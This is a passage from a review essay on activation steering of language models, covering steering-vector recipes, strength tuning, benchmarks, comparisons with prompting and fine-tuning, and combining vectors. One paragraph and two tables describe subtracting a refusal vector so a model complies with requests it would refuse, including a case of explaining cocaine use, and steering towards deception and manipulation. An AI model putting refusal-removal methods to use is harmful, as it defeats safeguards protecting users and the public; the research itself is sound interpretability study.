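On Llama-3.1-8B, the original recipe scored only 49.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it steers more than 500 concepts. The low score seems to be due mainly to the choice of token from which the recipe takes activations. A Llama prompt ends with four tokens that introduce the reply: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The original recipe always used the closing marker, which worked almost perfectly for moods but failed for most fears. The opening marker worked far better for those fears.

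Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore chose the token separately at each layer. Attention weights determine how much a token draws on each earlier token, and they picked whichever of the four tokens had the most attention weight on the instruction. They also replaced the label 1 with that amount of attention, because the same instruction affects some prompts more than others. For example, telling a model to act as someone afraid of snakes should change its answer about its greatest fear more than its answer about the colour of the sky.

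| Class | Closing marker (original) | Opening marker | Token chosen by attention | Same, with graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| Places | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

The Recursive Feature Machine contributes much less. A plain difference in means scored 42.1% with the original token, about seven points lower than the Recursive Feature Machine, and 74.4% with the token chosen by attention, about four points lower. It isn't obvious how to use graded labels with a difference in means, but linear regression can use them, and it reached 83.5% with them.

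The graded labels were tested at ten strengths and the original labels at only six. To check whether this explained the improvement, Davarmanesh and colleagues tested the original labels at all ten, and the average stayed at about 78%. The score for places fell from 78% to 73%. Adding strengths can't lower a score taken from the best one if everything else stays the same, so the two runs must have differed in some other way, and a gap of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

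A researcher who tested only the closing marker might have concluded that Llama-3.1-8B has no usable direction for most fears. Other reported failures of steering may have equally ordinary causes. For example, Bas and Novak had little success steering the same model to impersonate people such as Marie Curie, yet the personas here reached 93.6%. The behaviour may have been steerable with a better recipe, but the scoring here is also more forgiving, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the recipe.

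### Model size, other languages and prompting

According to UC San Diego, Beaglehole and colleagues wrote that newer and larger models were more steerable. The later experiments don't show such a clear trend. With the original yes-or-no labels, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.0%, better than the 78.2% of Llama-3.1-8B, but the newer Llama-3.3-70B scored only 74.7%. With graded labels, the 8-billion-parameter model did best of the three, and Llama-3.1-70B's score fell to 72.5%. Davarmanesh and colleagues had to use three times as many prompts to raise that score to 84.3%, barely above the 83.4% that the original labels achieved with the same prompts. A model's measured steerability evidently depends on how well the labels and number of prompts suit it, so comparing models under a single setup can't isolate the effect of size.

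Beaglehole and colleagues also report that a vector found using one language can steer answers in another. According to UC San Diego, steering worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English. This transfer suggests that the vectors act on something closer to meaning than to particular words, since a vector that only made English words for weddings and husbands more likely would be of little use in Hindi. I expect transfer to work better for fears and moods than for irony or polite indirection, which languages express in quite different ways.

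The evidence that steering beats prompting is narrower. Beaglehole and colleagues report that steering did better on specific tasks, such as translating Python code into C++. Wu and colleagues found that prompting did better than every steering method they tested on two Gemma models. These results are compatible, because steering can outperform prompting on some narrow tasks and still do worse across a broad collection of concepts.

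For most of the 512 concepts, an operator could also simply leave the instruction in the prompt, since the recipe derives its vector from that instruction and assumes the model responds to it. Steering offers more when the operator subtracts the vector. For example, telling a model to refuse a question as malicious yields a vector for refusal, and subtracting that vector makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, which asking it to comply rarely achieves. In one case reported by UC San Diego, the steered model explained how to use cocaine.

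### What 512 concepts say about generality

These experiments strongly support the claim that the procedure is general, at least for concepts of this kind. After the changes to tokens and labels, one recipe worked on nearly all of them in Llama-3.1-8B, and only the one-line instruction had to be designed for each concept. However, the 94.8% is an average over questions, so the share of concepts that passed all five questions could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%, depending on how the failures cluster.

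Davarmanesh and colleagues chose between versions of their recipe using the same 512 concepts on which they report its success, and held none out for a final test. For example, one version of the attention rule scored 78.2% and another 73.1%, and they continued with the better one. Five or six such choices probably wouldn't account for an improvement of 45 points, but they could make the final figure somewhat too high.

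The 512 concepts are also less varied than their number suggests. Within a class, the instructions largely follow one template with a different word filled in, and all five classes concern who the speaker seems to be and how that person feels. On the same model with the same original recipe, success ranged from 10% for fears to 99% for moods, so success depends heavily on the class. As a test of generality, this is closer to five kinds of behaviour than to 512. Success with fears is also weak evidence about honesty or sound reasoning, because a fear of marriage can show in a single sentence, while honesty and sound reasoning have to hold through long answers on subjects unrelated to the training prompts.

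The evidence for general settings is mixed. Beaglehole and colleagues steered the same layers for every concept in a given model, and the strengths they tried for each model span less than a factor of two. This is encouraging because it suggests that different concepts need similar strengths. But they picked the best strength for each question, so their results don't show how well any single strength would work. The settings don't carry over between models, since the strengths were between 0.55 and 1 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 15 and 21 for Qwen2.5-32B. They also combined vectors, which is a first step towards controlling several concepts at once.

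### Letting the context set the strength

Three of the four researchers behind the *Science* paper later replaced the fixed strength with one that a second vector calculates from the current activations. This is the method from Hsu and colleagues, Contextual Linear Activation Steering. For each target it needs two small datasets, usually about 200 labelled prompts to find the direction with a Recursive Feature Machine and ten prompts with model answers to train the rule for the strength.

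Hsu and colleagues tried it on eleven tasks, which are much more varied than the 512 concepts. The prompt never mentions the target. For example, the model sees a programming problem with no language specified and has to answer in C++. They tested four models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 50 new prompts per task, scored by GPT-5 mini or by exact match. The averages over the four models are:

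| Target | Fixed strength | Strength set by context |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5% | 93.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning in arithmetic | 42.0% | 76.0% |
| Translating into Chinese or French | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Answering exam questions truthfully | 58.5% | 79.5% |
| Complying with requests it would refuse | 62.0% | 80.3% |
| Writing a short personal summary | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Writing code in C++ | 57.0% | 62.5% |
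| Following instructions | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Ornate vocabulary | 81.8% | 77.0% |

Each figure is based on 200 answers, so differences of up to about five points could easily be chance. A fixed strength therefore did about as well for sentiment and vocabulary, qualities that should be present throughout an answer, like the moods among the 512 concepts. It did far worse on arithmetic and translation, where the right next word depends on what the model has already written. This fits the idea that steering at a fixed strength can control the manner of an answer but not a procedure the model has to carry out, although refusal is an exception and the gain in C++ was small.

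It isn't certain that the gain comes from adapting to the context, because the new method also learns a separate rule for each layer, while the fixed method in this comparison used one strength for all layers. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, an earlier method, also adapts to the input but multiplies every layer's adjustment by one common number. Using the same directions, it averaged 75.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 73.8% for a fixed strength and 83.6% for the new method. On the smallest model, it did slightly worse than a fixed strength. Hsu and colleagues suggest that it fails partly because activations differ in size from layer to layer, and partly because its gate learns to detect when a concept is present rather than how strongly to steer.

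In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a random direction scored about 25% with a fixed strength but 63% once the researchers had trained the rule that sets its strength. It was competitive with the real direction on six of the eleven tasks, including the four with the largest gains in the table. The choice of direction therefore made little difference on the tasks that improved most. For arithmetic and translation, the method looks more like a compact form of fine-tuning than like strengthening a concept that the model already represents as a direction.

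### Against LoRA and ReFT

That makes the comparison with actual fine-tuning important. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and ReFT trains small changes to its activations. Hsu and colleagues limited both to the smallest possible size, a rank-one change, and trained them on the same ten answers. The averages below leave out the task of complying with requests the model would refuse, because neither LoRA nor ReFT managed it:

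| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 52.5% | 64.0% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| LoRA | 62.4% | 78.8% | 82.9% | 77.9% |
| ReFT | 65.1% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 84.9% |
| Strength set by context | 58.3% | 86.3% | 83.5% | 88.4% |

Steering with a context-dependent strength came first on three models, though its lead over LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B is too small to be meaningful. On the smallest model, both kinds of fine-tuning beat it. Steering also had more training data, since it learned from the labelled prompts as well as the ten answers. Hsu and colleagues fairly point out that labels are much cheaper to collect than written answers, but the result applies to a setting where answers are scarce. Raising the rank of LoRA and ReFT didn't consistently improve them.

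For an operator who would otherwise search for a fixed strength, the time saved may matter as much as the accuracy. The search on Llama-3.1-70B took almost three hours per task, because the model had to write full answers at every strength, while training the context-dependent rule took under four minutes. But the operator still has to collect examples and train a new rule for each target, so the method makes a general procedure faster but doesn't provide general settings.

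Another advantage over fine-tuning, according to Hsu and colleagues, is that the operator knows what the direction represents. Averaged over layers, the directions from the Recursive Feature Machine detected their concepts with 93% to 97% accuracy, compared with 68% to 74% for those learned by LoRA and ReFT, which did slightly better than random directions. An operator can therefore use the same vector to monitor a behaviour and to steer it.

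Unlike the 512-concept test, these experiments included a check for side effects. Hsu and colleagues steered models towards arithmetic reasoning, refusal of unsafe requests or compliance with requests they would otherwise refuse, then ran all eleven tasks on each steered model. The context-dependent method was usually among the least damaging and avoided the worst losses seen with LoRA and ReFT. For every method, general instruction following barely declined, while performance on some of the narrower tasks fell considerably more.

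## The same method compared across kinds of behaviour

Testing one steering method on different behaviours can show which kinds of behaviour it suits. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on matters such as corrigibility and short-term thinking. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with difference-in-means vectors at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question at each strength, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. A question's "steerability" is the slope of a straight line fitted to the seven results.

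Steerability varied widely, both between behaviours and between questions about the same behaviour. On several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour it was meant to increase. The format of the questions explained part of the variation. For some behaviours steering worked better when the target answer was "A", and for others when it was "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in their training examples. The two models mostly agreed on which datasets were easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean the same order). Steerability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour, or on the questions used to represent it, than on the model.

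### Fifty behaviours at one layer

The 50 behaviours that Bas and Novak steered on Llama 3.1 8B cover a wider range, and the answers were open-ended. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers expressed each behaviour, from 0 to 100. For comparison, the researchers told the same model in one sentence who or what to be. The average scores for four of the five kinds of behaviour were:

| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
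|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | deception, manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

The fifth kind, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than prompting.

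These scores measure only how strongly an answer shows the behaviour. The steered answers also had low coherence, as mentioned earlier, and averaged only 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the prompted Llama and GPT-4 models. Steered models often dropped the user's question and talked about the trait instead. Bas and Novak report relevance and coherence for all behaviours together, so the personality answers may have been better than these averages, but a trait score of 90.8 doesn't by itself mean that the answers were usable.

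The effect of steering also varied among the misaligned behaviours. Steering raised hallucination by more than 60 points over prompting, but the category's average gain was 1.9. If the category held ten behaviours and both gains were over the same Llama baseline, hallucination alone would have added more than 6 points to the average, so steering must have done worse than prompting on average across the other nine. Hallucination may also be a special case, because a model that steering has made incoherent will probably make more things up anyway.

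### The inverted U

When Bas and Novak raised the steering strength from 1 to 20, trait expression peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Relevance and coherence fell throughout, to nearly zero at the highest strengths.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, found the same curve in a much larger experiment. They steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts. A language model then labelled each of 1.4 million answers as understeered if it lacked the concept, oversteered if it no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. As steering strength rose, the understeered share fell and the oversteered share rose, both steadily. The successful share is the remainder, so it can rise and then fall even though the other two shares each move in only one direction. For example, if the understeered share goes from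 70% to 35% to 5% while the oversteered share goes from 5% to 25% to 80%, the successful share goes from 25% to 40% to 15%.

The range of steering strengths that worked varied greatly in position and width between concepts, and less between prompts. Some concepts went from understeered to oversteered within a small range of strengths, while others could be steered successfully over a wide one. A single strength for every behaviour will therefore fail for some of them.

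A comparison between kinds of behaviour can also depend on the steering strengths used. When Bas and Novak varied the strength, persona archetypes and style cues peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. But in their final comparison, personality traits came first by almost 20 points, and persona archetypes did worse than misaligned behaviours. They don't explain the difference. Public figures came last both times, so that finding is much more certain than the lead of personality traits.

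### From enthusiasm to "hooray"

SteerEval, Xu and colleagues' three-level benchmark, includes enthusiasm as one of its steering targets. At the first level, the model should sound highly enthusiastic in any way. At the second, it should show this through celebratory emphasis, using energetic rather than neutral praise. At the third, it should use the word "hooray".

Each of the four domains has eight targets per level. The table gives average scores out of 4 on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, where each score is the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency. Each cell lists the three levels from broadest to most specific. RePS is the trained vector whose score on personality wording was mentioned earlier, and prompting means a plain instruction without examples.

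| Domain | Prompting | Difference in means | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.18 / 3.39 / 2.99 | 2.92 / 2.68 / 0.08 | 3.21 / 2.53 / 1.64 |
| Personality | 2.99 / 3.21 / 3.17 | 3.10 / 3.10 / 0.05 | 3.04 / 3.48 / 2.12 |
| Language features | 2.72 / 3.03 / 3.21 | 2.98 / 2.78 / 0.14 | 2.82 / 2.16 / 2.00 |
| Reasoning patterns | 3.08 / 3.52 / 3.17 | 2.04 / 1.64 / 0.01 | 2.69 / 1.90 / 1.13 |
| Average | 2.99 / 3.29 / 3.14 | 2.76 / 2.55 / 0.07 | 2.94 / 2.52 / 1.72 |

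At the broadest level, steering does about as well as prompting. Excluding the reasoning domain, difference-in-means steering averages 3.00 and prompting 2.96. At the most specific level, difference-in-means steering fails in every domain, while prompting does as well as it did at the broadest level.

Xu and colleagues chose a steering strength for each target using five validation questions, and their choices help to explain the failure. For 25 of the 32 most specific targets on Gemma, the best strength for the difference in means was 1, the lowest they chose for any target. At that strength, the answers were nearly as fluent and relevant as the unsteered model's, but almost never contained the required wording. So the score of 0.07 mostly reflects a vector that did very little, because the researchers found no strength at which it helped.

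A rough calculation suggests why one word is harder to add than a mood. Suppose a model is writing a 100-token answer, "hooray" has a one-in-a-million chance of coming next at each token, and steering raises the word's log-odds by the same amount every time. For the word to appear once on average, its chance per token must be 1%, so steering must raise the log-odds by about 9.2. Making the steering a quarter stronger raises them by about 11.6, which makes the chance 10%, and the word then appears about ten times. In an example from Fan and colleagues, too much steering with an emoji vector turns an explanation of machine learning into a row of emojis. A search that tries only whole-number strengths, like that of Xu and colleagues, could easily skip the right value. Enthusiasm leaves more room for error because many different words can express it and it can appear in every sentence.

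The narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because RePS also adds one vector at the same layer and scored 1.72, compared with 0.07 for the difference in means. The difference-in-means vector must therefore point in a poor direction for specific wording, and training can find a better one.

### Patterns of reasoning

The reasoning domain covers ways of reaching a conclusion, such as reasoning deductively from only the stated premises, which is one of its broadest targets. On Gemma, the difference in means scored 2.04 on the broadest targets, about a point lower than in the other domains but higher than the unsteered model's 1.04. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it scored 1.50, compared with 0.82 without steering and 3.43 with a prompt. RePS did better than the difference in means on both models, but slightly worse on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, at 1.84 against 1.93.

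Even these scores are weak evidence of whether steering can change how a model reasons. One question is about how the model decides whether a board game move is legal when the rules are ambiguous. In the target answer used for training, the model describes analysing the exact premises and avoiding assumptions, while in the contrasting answer it describes relying on intuition. A steered model can therefore score well by describing itself as a deductive reasoner, without deducing anything. The arithmetic task of Hsu and colleagues is a better test because the model has to carry out the steps, and steering at a fixed strength did poorly on it.

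### Where the two studies agree and differ

Bas and Novak tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B, as did Xu and colleagues, so we can largely set aside the model when comparing their results. Both found that steering is competitive with a simple prompt on broad personality traits. In SteerEval, steering with the difference in means scored 2.58 on these traits, and the plain prompt scored 2.46. But adding three pairs of example answers to the prompt raised its score to 3.25, so steering does well on personality partly because it is compared with a weak prompt.

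Bas and Novak found personality far easier to steer than other kinds of behaviour, but SteerEval found little difference between broad personality traits and broad language features, such as adding redundancy. With the difference in means, language features scored slightly higher on Llama (2.83 against 2.58), and personality scored higher on Gemma by a similarly small margin. When the target was a specific phrase, steering failed for personality as it did for everything else. Personality may look easy to steer mainly because researchers usually define traits broadly.

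Their findings on style probably differ for a similar reason. "Style" can mean repeating oneself in other words, which a model can do in many ways, or writing in all capitals, which it can do in only one. Fan and colleagues tested many targets of the second kind. Surface features such as emojis, capitals and bold type were the hardest to steer on all three models and with both of their steering methods. With a difference in means on Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 12% for surface features, 30% for conversational behaviours such as asking a clarifying question, and 27% for personas and topics. These rates are low partly because they cover the whole range of steering strengths, not only the best one for each concept. Bas and Novak put double spacing and capitals in the same category, so an average for "style" would have meant little.

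The results differ most on how much steering damages responses. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steering nearly halved relevance. On broad personality traits in SteerEval, it lowered Llama's rating for following the instruction only from 3.98 to 3.52 out of 4. Xu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each target, whereas Bas and Novak averaged over all their trials, which may well have included strengths above the most effective one. Poor tuning therefore probably caused much of the damage in Bas and Novak's study, although the judges and questions also differed.

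### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak explain their results by arguing that steering can shift how a model tends to speak but can't supply knowledge. In their view, a vector for Marie Curie can change the tone of an answer without adding facts about her life.

The model has the knowledge, since the same Llama model scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted. So the claim can only be that adding a vector doesn't make the model use what it knows. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that whether a vector works can depend on the layer where it is added. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a vector for "Paris" to prompts whose answer was London had no effect at the middle layer but changed the answer at layer 22 of 26. Steering OLMo-2-1B-Instruct also worked at a chosen layer but not at the middle one. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15 of 32, and acknowledge that other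 behaviours may need other layers.

Replacing one city with another is much easier than writing as Marie Curie, because it changes a single token and the operator has to know the desired answer in advance. A closer comparison is Davarmanesh and colleagues, who successfully steered Llama-3.1-8B to adopt personas. Their scoring was lenient, but their results still make it likely that steering can draw on some of the model's knowledge.

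The explanation also fails for behaviours that don't require knowledge. Using the word "hooray" takes no special knowledge, yet steering with a difference in means can't make Gemma do it. Reasoning deductively is clearly a disposition, but it was the hardest of the four domains to steer at the broadest level. The number of different answers that would count as success seems to matter at least as much as whether the behaviour is a disposition or requires knowledge. Almost any cheerful answer counts as enthusiastic, but an answer in the voice of Marie Curie has to get her field, period and manner right together, which may be why steering did worst on public figures. This is a conjecture, since neither study varied knowledge and specificity independently.

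### Predicting which behaviours will steer

In Bas and Novak's experiments, the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict how well a behaviour would respond to steering. Its correlation with steering success was −0.045. With only 50 behaviours, the true correlation could still be as high as 0.24, but a strong relationship is very unlikely. The result is hard to interpret, though, because Bas and Novak describe separation as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in trait scores in another.

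If they did measure distance between activations, noise is a likely reason for the null result. Suppose each of $N$ pairs gives the true difference $v$ plus independent random noise whose expected squared length is $\sigma^2$. The average $\hat v$ then has an expected squared length of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat v \rVert^2 = \lVert v \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

With $\lVert v \rVert = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, ten pairs give a squared length of 3, of which two thirds is noise. A hundred pairs give a shorter but better vector, with a squared length of 1.2, of which one sixth is noise. Consistent with this, Bas and Novak found that using more examples reduced the separation and improved steering. They also found that larger datasets allowed higher strengths before quality collapsed. Part of that advantage may only reflect scale, since a shorter vector would need a larger multiplier for the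 same push.

Braun had more success with measures that allow for noise. On 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, measured by their average cosine with the steering vector. If every difference $d_i$ has the same length $\ell$, this average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d_i \cdot v}{\ell\,\lVert v \rVert} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\ell}$$

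where $v$ is now the average of the $d_i$. For two differences of (3, 4) and (3, −4), the average is (3, 0), and the agreement is 3/5 = 0.6. So the length of the steering vector does carry information, but only relative to the length of the differences behind it. Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples overlapped less along the steering direction, which likewise depends on the spread of the examples as well as the distance between their means. These results may not carry over to open-ended text, but they don't contradict the null result of Bas and Novak, which probably concerned raw distance.

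Billa used the logit lens to predict how well steering would work on 24 groups of prompts, each with two possible answers. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which scores every token, to the activations of an earlier layer, giving the token the model would choose if it stopped there. Billa measured the share of prompts for which this token was the correct answer. The highest share at any layer predicted how far steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. For facts about continents on Llama-3.1-8B, the peak share was about 0.7 and steering raised the probability by 0.77. Where the peak was below 0.05, as for whether a number is odd or even, steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

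The prediction works partly because the logit lens and the steering test both concern the probability of a single next token, and in late layers they depend on nearly the same calculation. The prediction also required carefully matched prompts. Across groups with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was 0.18, which could be chance. A single token can't show how agreeable a model is, so the measure doesn't yet help with most behaviours operators care about.

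Fan and colleagues instead start steering and predict the result from the first six tokens. They run the same tokens through the model again without the vector and compare the activations. A classifier uses these comparisons to predict whether the full answer will be understeered, successful or oversteered. On 30 concepts left out of its training, its macro-F1 score, an average over the three outcomes in which 1 is perfect, was about 0.72 for difference-in-means vectors. Oversteering was the easiest to recognise, but the classifier labelled 20% to 37% of successful attempts as understeered. The direction in which the activations had moved was more informative than the distance. An operator can't use this method to choose which behaviours to attempt, but can use it to search for a strength with less computation. Fan and colleagues generated full answers for only the 20 most promising strengths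 for each prompt, and achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search with 11% as many tokens.

### What better tuning might change

RePS shows how much a better vector can help. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train it on pairs of answers to the same instruction $x$, an ordinary answer $y$ and one that contains the concept, $y^c$. With the vector added at a randomly chosen strength, training increases the quantity

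$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p$ is the steered model's probability, $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $\beta^{+}$ gives the concept answer more weight if the unsteered model assigns it a low probability. A second term removes the part of the activations along the vector and trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer. The same vector is thus trained both to add the concept and to suppress it. An earlier method penalised the steered model for moving away from the original one. Wu, Yu and colleagues thought this penalty unsuitable for targets as unnatural as mentioning a bridge in an answer about programming.

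On *AxBench* concepts, RePS outperformed earlier training objectives on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and came closer to matching prompting, but still did worse than it. In SteerEval, most of RePS's advantage at the most specific level is on Gemma, where it averaged 1.72, compared with about 0.8 on Qwen and 0.9 on Llama. Xu and colleagues took most of the RePS training settings from the earlier work on Gemma, so retuning might improve the results on Qwen and Llama. The range of strengths may also have been too narrow. For 10 of the 24 personality targets on Gemma, they chose a strength of 10 for RePS, the lowest they chose for any target, so a lower strength might have worked better.

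The choice of layer could also be improved. Xu and colleagues used one layer per model for every target, but Billa's results suggest that a later layer might suit exact wording better. Choosing a strength seems less of a problem for broad targets. In the three main domains on Gemma, difference-in-means steering at the first two levels worked best at strengths between 3 and 8, so one value might work tolerably for most of these targets.

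Better tuning would probably reduce the damage that Bas and Novak saw and make steering work for some of the behaviours that failed. It's less likely to make steering better than prompting at producing exact wording. When RePS gets the required phrase into Gemma's answers, the answers become less fluent. At the most specific level, fluency averaged 3.0 out of 4, compared with 3.7 for a prompt that asks for the phrase.

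## Several behaviours at once, and behaviours carried to new tasks

Most uses require more than a well-tuned vector for one behaviour. Someone who has a model draft emails may want them formal, assertive and brief at once, and the emails will be very different from the questions used to find the vectors. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested both combining behaviours and carrying them over to new tasks, and found large losses on each.

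### Thirty-six writing preferences

Their 36 preferences come from PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing in which each imagined user has several preferences, usually four. One user wants news summaries with a step-by-step structure, similes, ampersands and the style of a children's book. Another wants emails that are sharply critical and assertive, with short sentences and asides in brackets. PLUME's designers chose preferences that go together, so the benchmark should be a fairly easy test of combined vectors.

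Subbiah and colleagues made the vectors with the Persona Vectors procedure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each preference, they used answers to only five questions to choose between layers 16 and 20 and to find the steering strength that brought out the preference most while keeping average coherence at least 75 out of 100. On both models, steering worked best for bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone. It worked worst for rhyme, screenplays, tweets, question-and-answer structure, conditional sentences and the third person.

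They suggest that steering suits qualities that affect a whole text, rather than those that matter only in certain places, such as rhyme at the ends of lines. But a screenplay's layout affects every line, and emphatic capitals affect only a few words. They also suggest that steering works best for habits the models already have, which fits bullet points and step-by-step structure better.

### From short questions to summaries and emails

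Subbiah and colleagues found and tuned the vectors using short, general questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking. They then applied the same vectors to 125 summaries and 100 emails, based on documents such as news stories, film reviews and scientific abstracts. For many preferences, the vectors had a much weaker effect on these tasks, especially on summaries. Second-person narration and headers transferred badly on both models. The tweet style improved on both, but summaries are already short and may resemble tweets without any steering.

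We can't tell from this experiment how much of the loss comes from the vectors. One judge model scored the short answers from 0 to 100, and a different one scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, so part of the gap may reflect stricter judging. Subbiah and colleagues also kept the layer and strength they had chosen on the short questions, so a vector that failed on summaries might have worked at another strength. The result is better evidence against using the same settings for every task than against the vectors themselves, but an operator who tunes a vector on one task and uses it on another would face the same loss.

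### Adding a second, third and fourth vector

Subbiah and colleagues returned to the short questions and steered towards two preferences at once. Each cell below gives the average expression of the two preferences out of 100, then the change from steering them one at a time (in brackets), then the coherence of the answers.

| Way of combining | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Each vector at its own layer | 49.9 (−26.6), coherence 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9), coherence 47.7 |
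| Second vector made perpendicular to the first | 46.8 (−28.5), coherence 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7), coherence 56.0 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 45.4 (−29.9), coherence 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9), coherence 65.0 |
| Average of vectors scaled to length 1, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1), coherence 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7), coherence 94.5 |
| Average of vectors scaled to length 1, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1), coherence 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7), coherence 87.6 |

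Every method lost at least 15 points. On summaries and emails, expression fell further with each added vector, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2.

Much of this pattern may come from the strength at which each vector was applied. In the last two methods, the researchers multiplied the average by about twice the typical length of a steering vector at that layer. With two vectors, each was applied at about its natural length, a strength of roughly 1. With four, each had a strength of about 0.5. The search for single vectors had tried strengths up to about 5. If the vectors are perpendicular, the length of the combined vector also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ vectors. That would explain why these answers became more coherent but expressed the preferences less as vectors were added. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that the strength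 probably needs to rise with the number of vectors. Placing each vector at its own layer kept it at full strength, but the answers became incoherent.

So the experiment doesn't separate the effect of interference between vectors from the effect of doses that were too low or too high. It does show that settings tuned for single vectors are a poor guide to settings for combinations. The study doesn't compare steering with prompting, although each preference is a short phrase that an operator could put in the prompt. Other experiments on combined steering, described below, do make that comparison.

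### Compatible and conflicting preferences

The angle between two vectors partly determines whether they help or hinder each other. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between the vectors for five conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At layer 14, the vectors for casual and empathetic had a cosine of 0.46, and those for concise and expert had a cosine of −0.45.

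Suppose each vector has length 1, each tone's readout points along its own vector, and an operator applies both vectors at a strength of 8. Here is how far the two tones in each pair would shift:

| Way of combining | Casual and empathetic | Concise and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the vectors | 11.7 and 11.7 | 4.4 and 4.4 |
| Averaging them | 5.8 and 5.8 | 2.2 and 2.2 |
| Making the second perpendicular to the first | 8.0 and 10.0 | 8.0 and 2.8 |

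Making the second vector perpendicular to the first protects only the first tone. The expert vector no longer makes the answer less concise, but the concise vector still makes it less expert. Correcting both vectors, or raising both strengths, would treat the tones equally. To shift both tones by exactly 8, the operator needs a strength of 5.5 for each vector in the casual and empathetic pair, but 14.5 for each in the concise and expert pair. The combined vector then has length 9.4 for the compatible pair and 15.3 for the conflicting one. If general damage grows with the square of the length, the conflicting pair does about 2.7 times as much.

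People can be concise and expert at the same time, so a stronger push may overcome that conflict. But formal and informal tone, both among the 36 preferences, are opposites. If their vectors were exact opposites too, raising one tone would lower the other by the same amount, whatever strengths the operator chose. The operator could only switch between them, for example by opening formally and ending informally, much as Blas and colleagues switched vectors partway through an essay.

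### One layer or several

The simplest way to combine steering vectors, merging them into one, failed in an early test. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots steered Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about five behaviours: short-term thinking, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. Used alone, every vector except the one for sycophancy had some effect. The researchers then tried eight ways of merging the five vectors, summing or averaging them, with or without tuned strengths, and adding or subtracting the result. Only short-term thinking still moved substantially in the intended direction, and opposition to immigration generally moved the wrong way.

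Spreading the same vectors over layers 11 to 15 worked better. Short-term thinking and wealth-seeking responded about as well as they had when steered alone, but the effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were weaker and less stable. Spreading the vectors out avoids one large change at a single layer. However, the residual stream carries the earlier vectors forward, so each later vector is added to activations unlike those used to find it. Each behaviour also responds well at only a limited number of layers.

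Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used separate layers for instructions that a program can check, such as writing in lower case or avoiding a certain word. Each vector was a difference in means between requests with and without the instruction. For format instructions, they set the strength at each token by

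$$c = \bar z - x \cdot u$$

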